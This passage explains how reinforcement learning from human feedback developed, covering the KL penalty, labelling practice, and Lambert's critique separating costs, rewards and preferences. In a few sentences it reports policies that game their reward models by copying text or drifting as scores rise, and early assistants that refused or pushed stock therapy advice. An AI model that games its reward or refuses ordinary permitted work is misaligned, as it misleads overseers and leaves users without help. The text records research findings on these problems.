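Suppose the warm answer to the panicking presenter scores 1.3, and the policy has become 20 times as likely to write it as the reference model. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and the reward falls to 1.0. A gushing answer full of exclamation marks scores 1.5, but the policy is now 3,000 times as likely to write it, so the penalty is 0.8 and the reward falls to 0.7. The algorithm will therefore favour the warm answer, even though the reward model scores the gushing one higher.

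A factor of 20 can come from small changes to each word. If the policy makes each word of a 30-word answer 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17 times as likely. An answer that is less likely than under the reference model gets a small bonus, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. The average of the logarithm over all the answers the policy might give is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if the policy has not changed.

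The KL penalty came from control theory. In 2006 Emanuel Todorov studied problems in which a controller is penalized for every departure from what the system would do by itself, an approach later called KL control. Natasha Jaques and colleagues brought it to sequence generation in 2017, when they used rules of music theory to improve a pretrained network that composed melodies, and they applied it to dialogue in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues credit both papers. For a language model, this default behavior is whatever it learned to write in pretraining, so using the penalty this way makes sense only if there is a pretrained model worth staying close to.

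The penalty also determines how strongly a preference affects behaviour. The policy with the highest average R has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the warm and blunt answers, with scores of 1.3 and 0.2, are the only two possible, and the reference model gives them equally often. With β at 1, the best policy gives the warm answer three times as often as the blunt one, the same ratio in which labellers chose them. With β at 0.1, it gives the warm answer about 60,000 times as often. The comparisons are the same in both cases. They don't show whether a 75% preference should lead to the warm answer 75% of the time or practically always, so developers have to decide this when they choose β. (Direct preference optimisation, a later method, uses the same formula to train a policy without a separate reward model.)

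For the story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target for the KL divergence and let a program adjust β, as a thermostat adjusts the heating. If the target was 10 and the measured divergence was 11, β rose by 1%. If the divergence was below the target, β fell. This adjustment is feedback in the control engineer's sense and involves no people.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the reward model's scores kept rising while labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

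It was still unclear how strong the penalty should be. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for their main results. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, which seldom reduced the reward by more than 0.1, and wrote that the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary". They relied more on stopping training in time and on collecting new comparisons.

### From story endings to chat assistants

Ziegler and colleagues worked on two kinds of task. In the first, labellers saw a passage from a book with four possible continuations and chose the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. They also preferred the cheerful model, 77% of the time, to one trained on a program's ratings of how positive a text was. These labellers came from the same pool that had supplied the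 training data, so the researchers warn that such results show that the model fit the labellers' judgements well, not that those judgements captured what mattered.

The second task, summarising Reddit posts and news articles, went less well. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, which seemed implausibly high. The models had learned to copy from the source text. In the news summaries, 98% of the sentences came straight from the article, and labellers slightly preferred the output of a program that copied the article's first three sentences to the model's summaries. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a labeller in a hurry can check a copied sentence quickly. Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 of each kind and found 26 accurate for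 Reddit and 29 for news.

Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix this the following year. They asked labellers to choose between two summaries instead of four and supervised them much more closely. Labellers and researchers then agreed on 77% of a sample of comparisons, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another. The new models rephrased the posts instead of copying them, and people preferred their summaries to human-written ones. Part of this preference was due to the models' summaries being longer, but people still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length. The larger model also summarised news articles well, although its human feedback came only from Reddit posts. Later projects kept most of the design, including the loss for pairs, the single-number output layer and the separate value network.

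Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) next moved from summaries to conversation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They worked at Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees, and wanted an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". They had to choose these values themselves, since comparisons alone could not determine them. They built a chat window that shows two replies and lets the user pick one, and used it to compare models of different sizes, without any reinforcement learning. People preferred larger models up to 13 billion parameters but showed little preference between models with 13 billion and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two sizes were equally good, and blamed the result on the labellers' brief instructions and their incentive to finish quickly.

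Askell and colleagues also got more from each labelled comparison by first training the reward model on millions of ready-made comparisons from the internet, such as popular versus unpopular answers on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. This helped even with tasks unrelated to the internet data, and it helped large models most when they had only a few hundred labelled pairs.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to requests that OpenAI's customers had sent, which included writing stories, brainstorming, answering questions and editing text. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of good answers. RLHF made the models worse at some standard tests, so the researchers mixed some of the original pretraining into the reinforcement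 learning step, which reversed most of the decline. Their sequence of imitation, reward model and reinforcement learning became the standard version of RLHF.

Bai and colleagues used the chat window of Askell and colleagues to collect comparisons for full training. Some labellers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. Early policies were overcautious and recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. Refusals and stock advice scored well for harmlessness, and because labellers had picked the worse reply, the data contained little guidance on how to respond well to a harmful request. The researchers partly corrected the overcaution by training on more of the helpfulness prompts.

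For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues also retrained the models roughly weekly and sent labellers replies from the latest versions. With equal amounts of data, people preferred a policy trained using comparisons that included these newer replies to one trained using only comparisons of the original model's replies. Labellers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to real tasks.

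| Work | What labellers did | Amount of feedback | Labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Chose the best of four texts | 5,000 choices for each style, 60,000 for summaries | Freelancers through Scale AI |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Chose the better of two summaries | 64,832 comparisons | At least 36 contractors |
| Askell and colleagues | Chose the better of two replies | About 6,000 comparisons, used only for evaluation | US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
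| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranked four to nine answers | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | About 40 contractors |
| Bai and colleagues | Chose the more helpful or more harmful of two replies | About 162,000 comparisons | Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers, about 20 of whom supplied some 80% of the data |

Some conventions spread without much argument, such as using the reward model's score directly as the reward. Bai and colleagues did this for simplicity and because earlier work had, but they wrote that there was "no good reason" for it and suspected that penalizing bad answers more heavily would work better.

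### Labelling as a trade

Ziegler and colleagues bought their labels from Scale AI, a company that supplies human judgements for machine learning. Their program sent Scale a prompt and four answers, and Scale sent back a number from 0 to 3 identifying the best answer. The labellers did not need to know anything about the policy, and the researchers did not have to recruit anyone.

But the interface did not ensure that labellers applied the researchers' standards. Given four answers, two researchers picked the same one about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller did so only about 40% (chance would give 25%). In Baldwin's description, modular design requires agreed testing standards as well as interfaces, and here the standards were missing. The researchers had supplied written instructions and about 100 examples, but a labeller could evidently still think that a good summary was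 a copied one.

Stiennon and colleagues responded by working more closely with their labellers. They built their own website, trained and tested each labeller, answered questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements on video calls and dismissed the weakest workers. They still recruited through outside suppliers, and the training data took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Bai and colleagues instead let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and chose whom to keep by the quality of their conversations. Labellers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%, but people still liked the assistant trained on the data. Developers could thus contract out the judging, but had to choose how far the workers would also define quality.

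Ziegler and colleagues had collected labels for summaries while the policy trained, as in 2017. A bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and bad labels could influence the reward model before anyone caught them. They recommended working in batches instead, collecting the labels, training the reward model, freezing it, and training the policy before starting again. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this arrangement. Each job could then run on its own schedule, and a team could work on the reward model alone.

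Batches also produce a dataset that other people can use. A comparison consists of a prompt, two texts and a choice, so it can train any network that reads text, whereas Christiano's comparisons of Hopper clips would have been of little use to anyone without the same simulated robot. Askell and colleagues trained reward models on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had published. Bai and colleagues combined the same comparisons with their own without losing accuracy on either, then published their helpfulness data and urged others to do the same.

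The pipeline also spread through shared code. Ziegler and colleagues took their reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from OpenAI's public Baselines library. They released code for their own pipeline, but only for a smaller model and for labels collected in advance. Open-source libraries such as TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning) later packaged the same steps for other models. By the end of 2022, *Constitutional AI* could describe its RLHF training as the process of Bai and colleagues with some of the data left out. It then used AI feedback for harmlessness.

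### Lower cost or a new separation

Sceptics can accept this and still deny that it separated any ideas. Ziegler and colleagues describe their method as a straightforward application of reward learning to language, and Ouyang and colleagues call theirs a direct application of RLHF. The loss, the reward model and the division between learning a goal and learning behaviour were all in place in 2017. On this account, language models made an existing design practical, just as faster computers made Thurstone's calculations practical without changing his law.

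The objection is at least partly wrong about the amount of work involved. Christiano and colleagues could train an agent to play an Atari game with about five hours of labelling. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelling, and about 320 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) for the reinforcement learning of their larger model alone. But each additional task took less work, because the same reward model for text can score a poem, a recipe or advice to a nervous speaker, whereas a reward predictor trained on Pong cannot score a backflip.

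That generality saved money and also gave the parts a common format, which they need if different people are to supply them. In 2017 a predictor took the joint positions of one robot or the screen of one game. With language models, every part could exchange prompts and answers as text. Bai and colleagues trained seven policies, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against the same reward model. Companies could buy labels, publish datasets and share code only because the format was the same everywhere. The parts themselves were old, but people could now build them more separately.

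The KL penalty suggests that language models made the ideas less separate. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only style and relied on the penalty, which they describe as an important part of the task definition, to keep the stories coherent and on topic. A designer who wanted cheerful stories thus put the cheerfulness in the reward model but left the coherence to the reference model, where nobody had specified it. Part of the goal was therefore already in the policy's starting point, whereas Christiano and colleagues had kept the goal in the reward and started the policy from random movements.

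## Fifth view: the ideas were joined without being separated in meaning

The KL penalty shows that developers can keep the parts of a program separate while spreading a single goal across them. On the fifth view, something similar happened to the ideas behind RLHF. RLHF uses labellers' choices where control engineers use costs and game programmers use points, and the training algorithm can process all three because they are expressed as numbers. Lambert and colleagues argue that they are still different kinds of thing, and that researchers combined them without settling how they differ.

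A meter measures the 40 joules of energy a robot uses to cross a room, and the rules of an Atari game determine that a player has scored 40 points, but nothing comparable settles whether the poem a labeller prefers is the better of two. In February 2025, for example, Lambert asked Claude and ChatGPT for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem has neat rhymes and a fish that never tires of her small bowl. In the other, the fish supposedly remembers only three seconds, so each lap feels new.

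### Costs, rewards and preferences

Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his 2026 course, summarises the argument as "Costs ≠ rewards ≠ preferences". In his account, costs come from control engineering, where they are physical and measurable and often have a clear optimum. Rewards come from psychology, and reinforcement learning adopted them as a convenient number to maximise. Preferences belong to people, depend on their relations with others and keep changing, so it is not obvious that a single number can express them. He blames many of the biases in RLHF on the decision to treat preferences as rewards.

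On his blog, Interconnects, Lambert also distinguishes them by where they come from. Engineers choose a cost to get the behaviour they want, and a game or other environment sends a reward, but developers fit a model of preferences to choices people made earlier. The robot's meter measures its current trip across the room, while the poem's score is an estimate based on labellers' opinions of other poems.

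The distinction between costs and rewards is the weaker one. Changing the sign turns one into the other, so a cost of 40 joules for the robot is equivalent to a reward of −40. Lambert points to a practical difference in that costs tend to vary smoothly, while rewards may be rare. A program easily learns to keep a pole balanced if it earns a reward for every moment the pole stays up. Swinging a hanging pole upright is much harder to learn if the only reward comes at the top. But this difference comes from the habits of the two fields, since an engineer can write a cost that changes only at the goal and a game can award points at every step.

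Costs also depend more on human judgement than the word "measurable" suggests. Suppose a robot can cross the room in 10 seconds using 40 joules, or in 5 seconds using 70. These measurements don't determine which crossing is better. If the designer adds 4 to the cost for every second, the slow crossing costs 80 and the fast one 90. If the designer adds 8, they cost 120 and 110. The amount added per second is somebody's preference, which the designer has written down and left unchanged. The argument is therefore strongest for preferences that nobody can write down, such as a liking for one poem over another.

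### Four assumptions and six presumptions

Lambert and colleagues divide the premises of RLHF into assumptions, which a theory states openly, and presumptions, which people follow in practice without stating. A premise can change from one to the other when it moves between fields. Some economists openly assume that they can compare and combine different people's utilities, and other economists can dispute that assumption. Developers who train one reward model on everybody's choices rely on much the same premise but seldom have to defend it.

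| Type | Premise | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | People have preferences and goals | Philosophy, as early as Aristotle's *Topics* |
| Assumption | Any preference or goal is measurable as a quantity | Utilitarianism and decision theory |
| Assumption | More reward means better behaviour | Animal psychology and reinforcement learning |
| Assumption | Problems of maximising reward have optimal solutions | Optimal control |
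| Presumption | A finite amount of data is enough to reach those solutions in complex environments | Deep reinforcement learning |
| Presumption | A reward function works even though preferences shift with time and context | Expected utility theory, as RLHF applies it |
| Presumption | Choices between pairs can serve as a basis for human values | The collection of comparison data |
| Presumption | One model can represent many people by combining their preferences | Economics and the training of reward models |
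| Presumption | The only preferences in the model come from the collected data | The training of reward models |
| Presumption | RLHF extracts people's preferences uniformly | Reinforcement learning on language |

The premises about measurement had critics in the fields they came from. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. A labeller might pick the neat rhymes while wishing they enjoyed stranger poems, but the record would contain only the choice. Lambert and colleagues also cite economists who doubt that preferences exist, except as a researcher's shorthand for habits, social norms, duties and legal constraints. RLHF adopted the practice of measuring preferences without adopting these doubts about it.

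The choice may also depend on when the labeller makes it. On Interconnects, Lambert lists well-known effects: people come to like what they see often, repeat what has brought them something pleasant, and return to their usual level of happiness after a change. A labeller who has read 200 rhyming poems may have grown fond of rhyme or tired of it, but training treats the first choice and the 200th as independent evidence of one fixed taste. The robot's designer doesn't have this problem, because a joule doesn't change over time.

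The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem lets a designer represent preferences by a utility function if they satisfy four axioms. In his lecture, Lambert says that essentially none of its conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on how people present the options, can be intransitive and have many dimensions. This goes too far, because although intransitive choices do violate an axiom, a labeller who cares about rhyme, length and wit can still rank every gamble between poems consistently. A labeller whose taste changes overnight could also satisfy all four axioms on both days, with a different utility function each day. Drift causes a problem when developers use a reward model trained on the first day's choices to represent the labeller's preferences on the second.

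The premises about maximising reward lost a different kind of support. In the Atari game, the rules define better play as scoring more points. Lambert and colleagues note that in animals, secondary rewards work because they predict primary ones, such as food. A reward model's score resembles a secondary reward because it predicts which poem a labeller would choose, but RLHF uses it as a primary one. An animal that follows a misleading signal eventually finds no food, but the policy gets no such correction unless developers collect new comparisons.

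The confidence that optimal solutions exist came from control theory. Bellman's method finds one when the rewards and transition probabilities are fixed and the agent observes the full state. A policy writing a poem has access to the prompt and the words so far, but not to the reader's taste, so Lambert and colleagues classify language as a partially observed problem.

Their claim that a model of preferences has no best solution is too broad. A frozen reward model gives the same poem the same score every time. With a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the policy that maximises the average score minus the penalty. That policy is optimal for that objective, but readers may still dislike the poems it produces. Preferences are also not the only reason RLHF lacks the guarantees of older methods. Proofs for small tables of states do not generally carry over to large neural networks, even when the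 reward is points in a game.

The other presumptions concern what happens to a choice after the labeller makes it. Bai and colleagues let labellers use an eight-point scale to mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but trained the reward model only on which reply they preferred. A slight preference for the poem about the forgetful goldfish would leave the same record as a strong one, and that record would not show whether the labeller thought either poem was good. Every comparison then counts equally in the loss. Lambert and colleagues ask whether instructions about healthcare should count the same as choices about food.

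The reward model also starts as a language model and keeps tendencies from its pretraining, including social prejudices. If it gives rhyming text higher scores, the reason may be its pretraining rather than the labellers. Lambert and colleagues therefore suggest testing how much the choice of pretrained model affects the result.

Developers can act on these presumptions without believing any of them. Ouyang and colleagues did not assume that their labellers' choices represented human values in general, and their training procedure would have been the same if they had.

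### The two meanings of "value"

The word "value" can mean a predicted score or what people care about, and readers can confuse the two. Suppose a reward model has learned to favour long poems. After the first verse, a value function might predict the finished poem's score almost exactly. The developers could truthfully report that their system had learned accurate values, because it could recognise when a poem would be long. But a reader could easily take the report to mean that the system had learned what makes a poem worth reading.

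Even Lambert and colleagues, who warn about this ambiguity, use the word "value" inconsistently. They prefer the name "reward model" because the model is a target for optimisation, not an accurate representation of human values. Yet they call the layer that outputs the reward a "value head", though its output is neither an estimate of future reward nor a moral principle. They also describe using reward models as a way of encoding values into the system.

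Claims of neutrality can be misread in a similar way. Leike and colleagues wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), in a passage Lambert and colleagues quote, that their approach was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", given enough feedback. This is plausible as a technical claim, because the same program can learn from people who judge poems by their piety or from people who judge them by their wit. It doesn't show that the method is fair to every ethical view, as readers might assume, or that the ethics it learns will be good. Lambert and colleagues respond that the organisation building an application has to specify its ethics and explain whose preferences it includes.

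This is evidence about how researchers write, and a value function calculates the same numbers whatever it is called. The wording matters mainly when people rely on a technical report to decide whether a system is fit to use.

### Two claims about origins

Bernoulli had already applied ideas about utility quantitatively in 1738, although Lambert and colleagues say this first happened in 1931, when Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* appeared. Bernoulli's rule implies that someone with 100 ducats should be indifferent between keeping them and tossing a fair coin to end up with either 50 or 200, even though the average result of the toss is 125. In his lecture, Lambert makes the more defensible claim that Ramsey was the first to quantify preference and belief together. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book keeps the broader claim.

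The paper and the book also say that control theory produced "utility-to-go", a prediction of the utility still to come, in work on analogue circuits in 1960. They cite *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960), which describes a different invention, Adaline. This was a machine about the size of a lunch pail that learned to classify simple patterns, such as the letters T, G and F. An operator set a pattern on a four-by-four grid of switches, entered the correct output and read the error from a meter. The operator then adjusted 17 controls so that each removed a seventeenth of the error. For example, if the meter showed 26 instead of 60, each control raised the reading by 2 to make up the missing 34.

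This procedure does not need to predict future rewards, because the operator supplies the right answer immediately. Widrow and Hoff credit Samuel's checkers program for the numerical evaluation of positions on the way to a goal. Widrow turned to rewards only later, in his blackjack work with Gupta and Maitra, published as *Punish/Reward* (1973). Bellman's work in the 1950s is a better origin for predictions of future reward.

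Neither correction undermines the distinction between costs, rewards and preferences. Adaline even illustrates it, because its average squared error is clearly a cost, with a smooth bowl shape and a definite lowest point. Lambert and colleagues placed Adaline in the history of reward, which suggests that costs and rewards are easily confused.

### Whether the difference matters

Engineers can accept most of this argument and deny that it is a problem. An interface requires only a number of the right type, such as −40 from the robot, 40 from the game or 1.3 from a reward model. In 2017, existing algorithms learned from a predicted reward with nearly the same settings as from an ordinary one. If people like the resulting assistant, its builders do not need to agree on what the numbers mean.

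Some of Lambert's own writing supports this reply. On Interconnects, he observes that when developers measure several models as one system, the components are often suboptimal individually but work well together. In his book, he says that RLHF research is in practice about "empirical alignment", meaning better performance at specific skills rather than a measured fit to specific values. A reward model could represent preferences inaccurately and still train a policy that people like.

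The reply is convincing for anything developers measure in the finished system. If readers prefer the trained policy's poems in a fresh comparison, it has improved at writing poems for those readers, whatever the score meant. But developers train policies for many more situations than they can check, and in the unchecked ones they rely on what the number means. If the robot makes the same crossing with 30 joules instead of 40, it has saved energy, but a poem whose score has risen from 2 to 4 may be worse. Stiennon and colleagues found this with summaries when they pushed the scores too high, and developers can't tell from the number's format that it could happen.

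However, that failure alone does not show that preferences are a different kind of thing. Any reward learned from limited data can mislead a policy. The Pong predictor from 2017 also went wrong, even though it learned from a program with perfectly consistent preferences. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to separate errors caused by limited data from errors that arise because the data came from people.

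Researchers could train one reward model on people's choices between poems and another on the choices of a program that follows a fixed rule, with random mistakes added until its choices are as inconsistent as the people's. They would then optimise a policy against each reward model. If both policies start to fail at about the same point, and more comparisons help both equally, preferences behave like any other noisy measurement and the engineers are right. If the policy trained on people's choices keeps failing as the data grows, and the failures depend on who judged the poems, when they judged them, or how the screen displayed them, the fifth view gains support.

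The 2017 experiments came close to this comparison. On most of the Atari games, agents trained on human choices did nearly as well as agents trained on a program's choices. This favours the engineers' view, but Atari games have a score, and much of the disagreement over poems arises because poems have no equivalent.

Lambert and colleagues propose smaller tests. One checks whether labelling many examples changes a labeller's preferences, for instance by showing the same two goldfish poems again at the end of the day. Another checks whether a reward model's score stays the same when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. They also want developers to publish the reward during training alongside the reward model's accuracy, to show whether the policy was still improving by people's standards when its score peaked.

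Experiments cannot show whether developers ever thought of the ideas as separate, but their papers offer some evidence. Bai and colleagues saw no good reason to use the preference score directly as a reward, so they evidently knew that the two could differ, but they equated them anyway.

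## Whether the ideas were handed down or rediscovered

Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF inherited assumptions from control theory and the study of preferences, which implies that somebody passed them on. Their timeline of this history uses direct links for technologies that developed continuously, with later researchers building on earlier work, and arrows for motivations and conceptual links. An arrow may mean only that two ideas are alike, so a historian can draw one between people who never read each other.

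Luce's rule goes wrong when two options are nearly identical, whether a developer learned it from Luce or worked it out alone. But a developer who learned it from the literature on choice has probably also read about this problem, through the example of the red and blue buses. A field that rediscovered the ideas may have had to find the objections again.

### What counts as evidence

The most useful citations show which ideas the authors took from earlier work. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, credited earlier work on music and dialogue for their KL penalty. Other citations only acknowledge that related work exists, and some authors copy them from other people's reference lists. In 2003 Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury traced repeated misprints in references and estimated that only about a fifth of the people who cite a paper have read it. A missing citation is also hard to interpret,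 because researchers seldom cite anyone for an idea everyone in their field knows.

People also carry ideas between projects without citing anything. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown all worked on the 2017 algorithm. Christiano and Leike later worked on InstructGPT, and Amodei and Brown on the assistant of Bai and colleagues. The ideas were therefore clearly handed down between 2017 and 2022, though it is uncertain whether they were in the decades before.

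Notation can show which literature somebody learned from. Christiano and colleagues write σ¹ ≻ σ² when a person prefers the first clip to the second, using the curved sign economists use for preferences. They also write π for the policy and r for the reward, as textbooks on reinforcement learning do, whereas control engineers usually write u for an action and minimise a cost. They had evidently learned from both literatures, either directly or through other people's work.

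Participants' accounts, such as Werbos's, can reveal connections missing from reference lists, but memory is unreliable. Bellman recalled that he chose the name "dynamic programming" in 1950 to hide his mathematics from Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who disliked the word "research". Wilson took office in 1953, after Bellman had published under that name.

### The overlap at RAND

The best place to look for early transmission of these ideas is the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Von Neumann, who had worked on the theory of utility, was a consultant there from the late 1940s. Kenneth Arrow, who studied the problem of combining different people's preferences, spent summers there in the same period. Bellman, who developed the method for making decisions in sequence, visited before joining the staff in 1952.

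Arrow's 1951 theorem came directly from a question about von Neumann's game theory. Olaf Helmer, a philosopher at RAND, was uneasy about applying the theory to international relations, because it gives each player a utility and a country is not a person. Arrow expected to answer him with a short explanation of how economists derive a society's preferences from those of its members. Trying to write it, he found that no method of doing so could meet a few reasonable conditions.

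Lloyd Shapley, who worked at RAND before and after his doctorate at Princeton, links von Neumann to the study of sequential decisions. In Shapley's 1953 paper on stochastic games, two players' choices determine both an immediate payoff and the probabilities of moving to the next state. With only one player, such a game is a Markov decision process. Von Neumann submitted the paper to the journal on Shapley's behalf, so he knew of it.

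Neither example extends as far as RLHF. Developers who knew Arrow's theorem would have had reason to be wary of training one reward model on many people's choices, but Christiano and colleagues cite neither Arrow nor von Neumann. RAND also did not necessarily spread methods of calculation. The historian Robert Leonard reports a recurring opinion that game theory gave RAND's systems analysts qualitative insights, such as the importance of credible threats, but few numerical solutions. That kind of influence can't be traced by looking for shared formulas.

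Bellman and Kalaba were both at RAND in 1963 when they published their inverse problem, which was to find the goal that explains a given behaviour. Utility theorists and control theorists worked there too, but inverse reinforcement learning appeared under that name only decades later. Proximity can explain how an idea might have spread, but evidence is still needed that it did.

### Recht's case for inheritance

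In *The Irrational Decision* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Benjamin Recht makes a broader case that the ideas were handed down. According to the publisher's description (Ingram Academic, 2026), mathematicians in the 1940s set out to design computers that would act as ideal rational agents under uncertainty, and they settled on a definition of rationality in which every decision is a statistical question of risk. That definition came to shape how people understand rationality in general.

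According to Bultheel's (2026) review of *The Irrational Decision* for the Mathematical Association of America, the book begins with the wartime development of computers and figures such as Claude Shannon, Wiener and von Neumann. It then covers George Dantzig's linear programming, a method for minimising a quantity within fixed limits, followed by dynamic programming and Kalman's work on control. Later chapters cover games, medical trials and machine learning.

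An early problem in this tradition was to find the cheapest diet that would keep an American healthy. According to Kun (2026), a mathematician and programmer, a team of human "computers" spent 120 person-days solving one version by Dantzig's method. Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, another review, describes a diet of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans that cost less than $40 a year. The economist George Stigler had found that diet by trial and error, and Dantzig's method later produced one that was 24 cents cheaper. By the definition, the rational choice is the cheapest diet that meets the nutritional requirements, whether or not anybody would want to eat it.

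RLHF applies the same definition twice. Developers fit the reward model by minimising an average loss over recorded choices, then train the policy to maximise an average reward. In Kun's summary, Recht thinks such methods suit problems whose objective is unambiguous, measurable and stable over time, provided those involved agree that a mathematical solution is good enough. Labellers' tastes in poetry hardly meet these conditions, but a frozen reward model's output is measurable and stable, so developers can treat it as the objective and proceed as Dantzig did.

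The resemblance alone doesn't show how the definition got from the 1940s to RLHF. The reviewers report no simple line of descent. Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them* calls the story Recht tells "necessarily messy". Reboot describes a dialectic in which better algorithms and computers led researchers to new problems, which in turn led to better algorithms.

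Kun objects that the people who dreamed of a computational utopia were largely different from the behavioural economists, medical boards and executives who later appealed to rationality. If there is a direct connection, he writes, the book does not present the evidence. His objection weakens Recht's claims about public policy much more than those about machine learning, because medical boards could have got their statistics without computers, while machine learning researchers use the methods whose history Recht describes.

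Cho, a machine learning researcher whose training and career have centred on minimising average losses, writes in *The Irrational Decision by Recht* (2026) that his own thinking began to resemble that process. Faced with a problem, he would look for a measurable objective and a systematic way to optimise it. A student can acquire this habit from textbooks and exercises without reading von Neumann, so it may not appear in a reference list. Cho is only one person, but his experience is a plausible example of how a definition could spread through a field.

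Reboot also mentions a footnote in which Recht recalls Marvin Minsky mocking his machine learning work as a revival of optimisation from the 1930s. This could support either explanation, since Recht may have learned the old methods from people who had kept using them, or arrived at similar methods because he had a similar problem.

### One formula, several origins

The Bradley–Terry model is the clearest case of rediscovery. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952, more than twenty years after Zermelo had published the same method for chess. Arpad Elo, a physics professor, later designed a similar system for rating chess players, which the US Chess Federation adopted in 1960. He assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve, much as Thurstone had assumed for judgements of handwriting. The federation later replaced the bell curve with the Bradley–Terry formula.

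In the later version, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 191 points gives an expected score of 0.75, so it corresponds to the gap of 1.1 between the warm and blunt answers. After each game, a player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score and K sets the size of the adjustment. If K is 20, the favourite gains 5 points for winning and loses 15 for losing. The loss that trains a reward model treats surprising choices in the same way.

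The 400 in chess ratings is a convention with no deeper justification, so finding it elsewhere is good evidence of borrowing. Bai and colleagues reported comparisons between their models in Elo points, and converted one point of reward-model score into about 174 Elo points, which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. Nobody would reach that number independently, so this part of their work must come from chess, directly or through somebody else. The formula alone would be much weaker evidence, because many different arguments lead to it.

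RankNet, which Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2005, is a harder case. They wanted to rank web search results. People had graded some results for relevance, and the researchers turned differences in grade into preferences between pairs. They trained a neural network to score each result, used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference between two scores into the probability that one result should rank above the other, and minimised the cross-entropy loss. For ties, the target probability was one half.

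Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward predictor in almost the same way twelve years later, including how they treated ties. RankNet could also score pages that nobody had graded, so it had already overcome a limitation of Zermelo's method. However, it did not use the scores to train a policy. Advocates of the third view can still credit the 2017 work with training a policy on learned scores, but not with introducing a neural network that learns scores from comparisons.

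Christiano and colleagues do not cite RankNet. They may have thought of the loss themselves, since anyone who combines the Bradley–Terry formula with a neural network is likely to arrive at it, or they may have known it as common practice in machine learning. The equation and the missing citation are consistent with both explanations, so they don't show which is right.

### The bus superintendent

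The economist John Rust's work on bus engines comes close to inverse reinforcement learning. In a 1987 paper, he studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the buses of Madison, Wisconsin. Every month Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Old engines cost more to run and might break down, but replacement was expensive. Rust had about ten years of mileage and replacement records, and wanted to infer the costs that would explain Zurcher's decisions.

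He assumed that Zurcher was minimising costs over the long run, and that some of what Zurcher knew about each bus was missing from the records. If those missing factors follow the lopsided bell curve in McFadden's theory of choice, the probability of keeping an engine at mileage x is

P(keep | x) = e^(v_keep(x)) / [ e^(v_keep(x)) + e^(v_replace(x)) ]

where v is the value of each option, including its effect on all later months. If Zurcher replaces 5% of the engines in a month at some mileage, for instance, keeping them must be worth about 2.9 more than replacing them.

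That gap combines the current month's costs with future costs. To separate the two, Rust's program started with an estimate of the costs, solved Bellman's equation to get the values, and compared the resulting probabilities with Zurcher's decisions. It then adjusted the estimate and repeated the process. Rust could use the finished model to predict how many engines the garage would buy if their price rose, which he could not have done from a record of past purchases alone.

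Rust combined Luce's rule for choices with Bellman's method for sequences thirteen years before Ng and Russell published their algorithms. He also allowed for decisions that look inconsistent, while Ng and Russell began by assuming an optimal policy. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues extended inverse reinforcement learning to allow for such decisions too. In the simplest version of their model, the probability of a course of action is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Christiano and colleagues later used the same quantity to compare clips.

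When Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, he described economics as the closest existing work and mentioned an early study of firms' hiring decisions and Rust's research on estimating Markov decision processes. The question therefore had a known precedent, although computer scientists developed their own algorithms and the work looks like rediscovery if one compares only the equations.

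### What the RLHF papers cite

Lambert and colleagues write that the RLHF literature rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from behaviour, even though this is closely related to learning one from comparisons. They attribute this omission mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable method.

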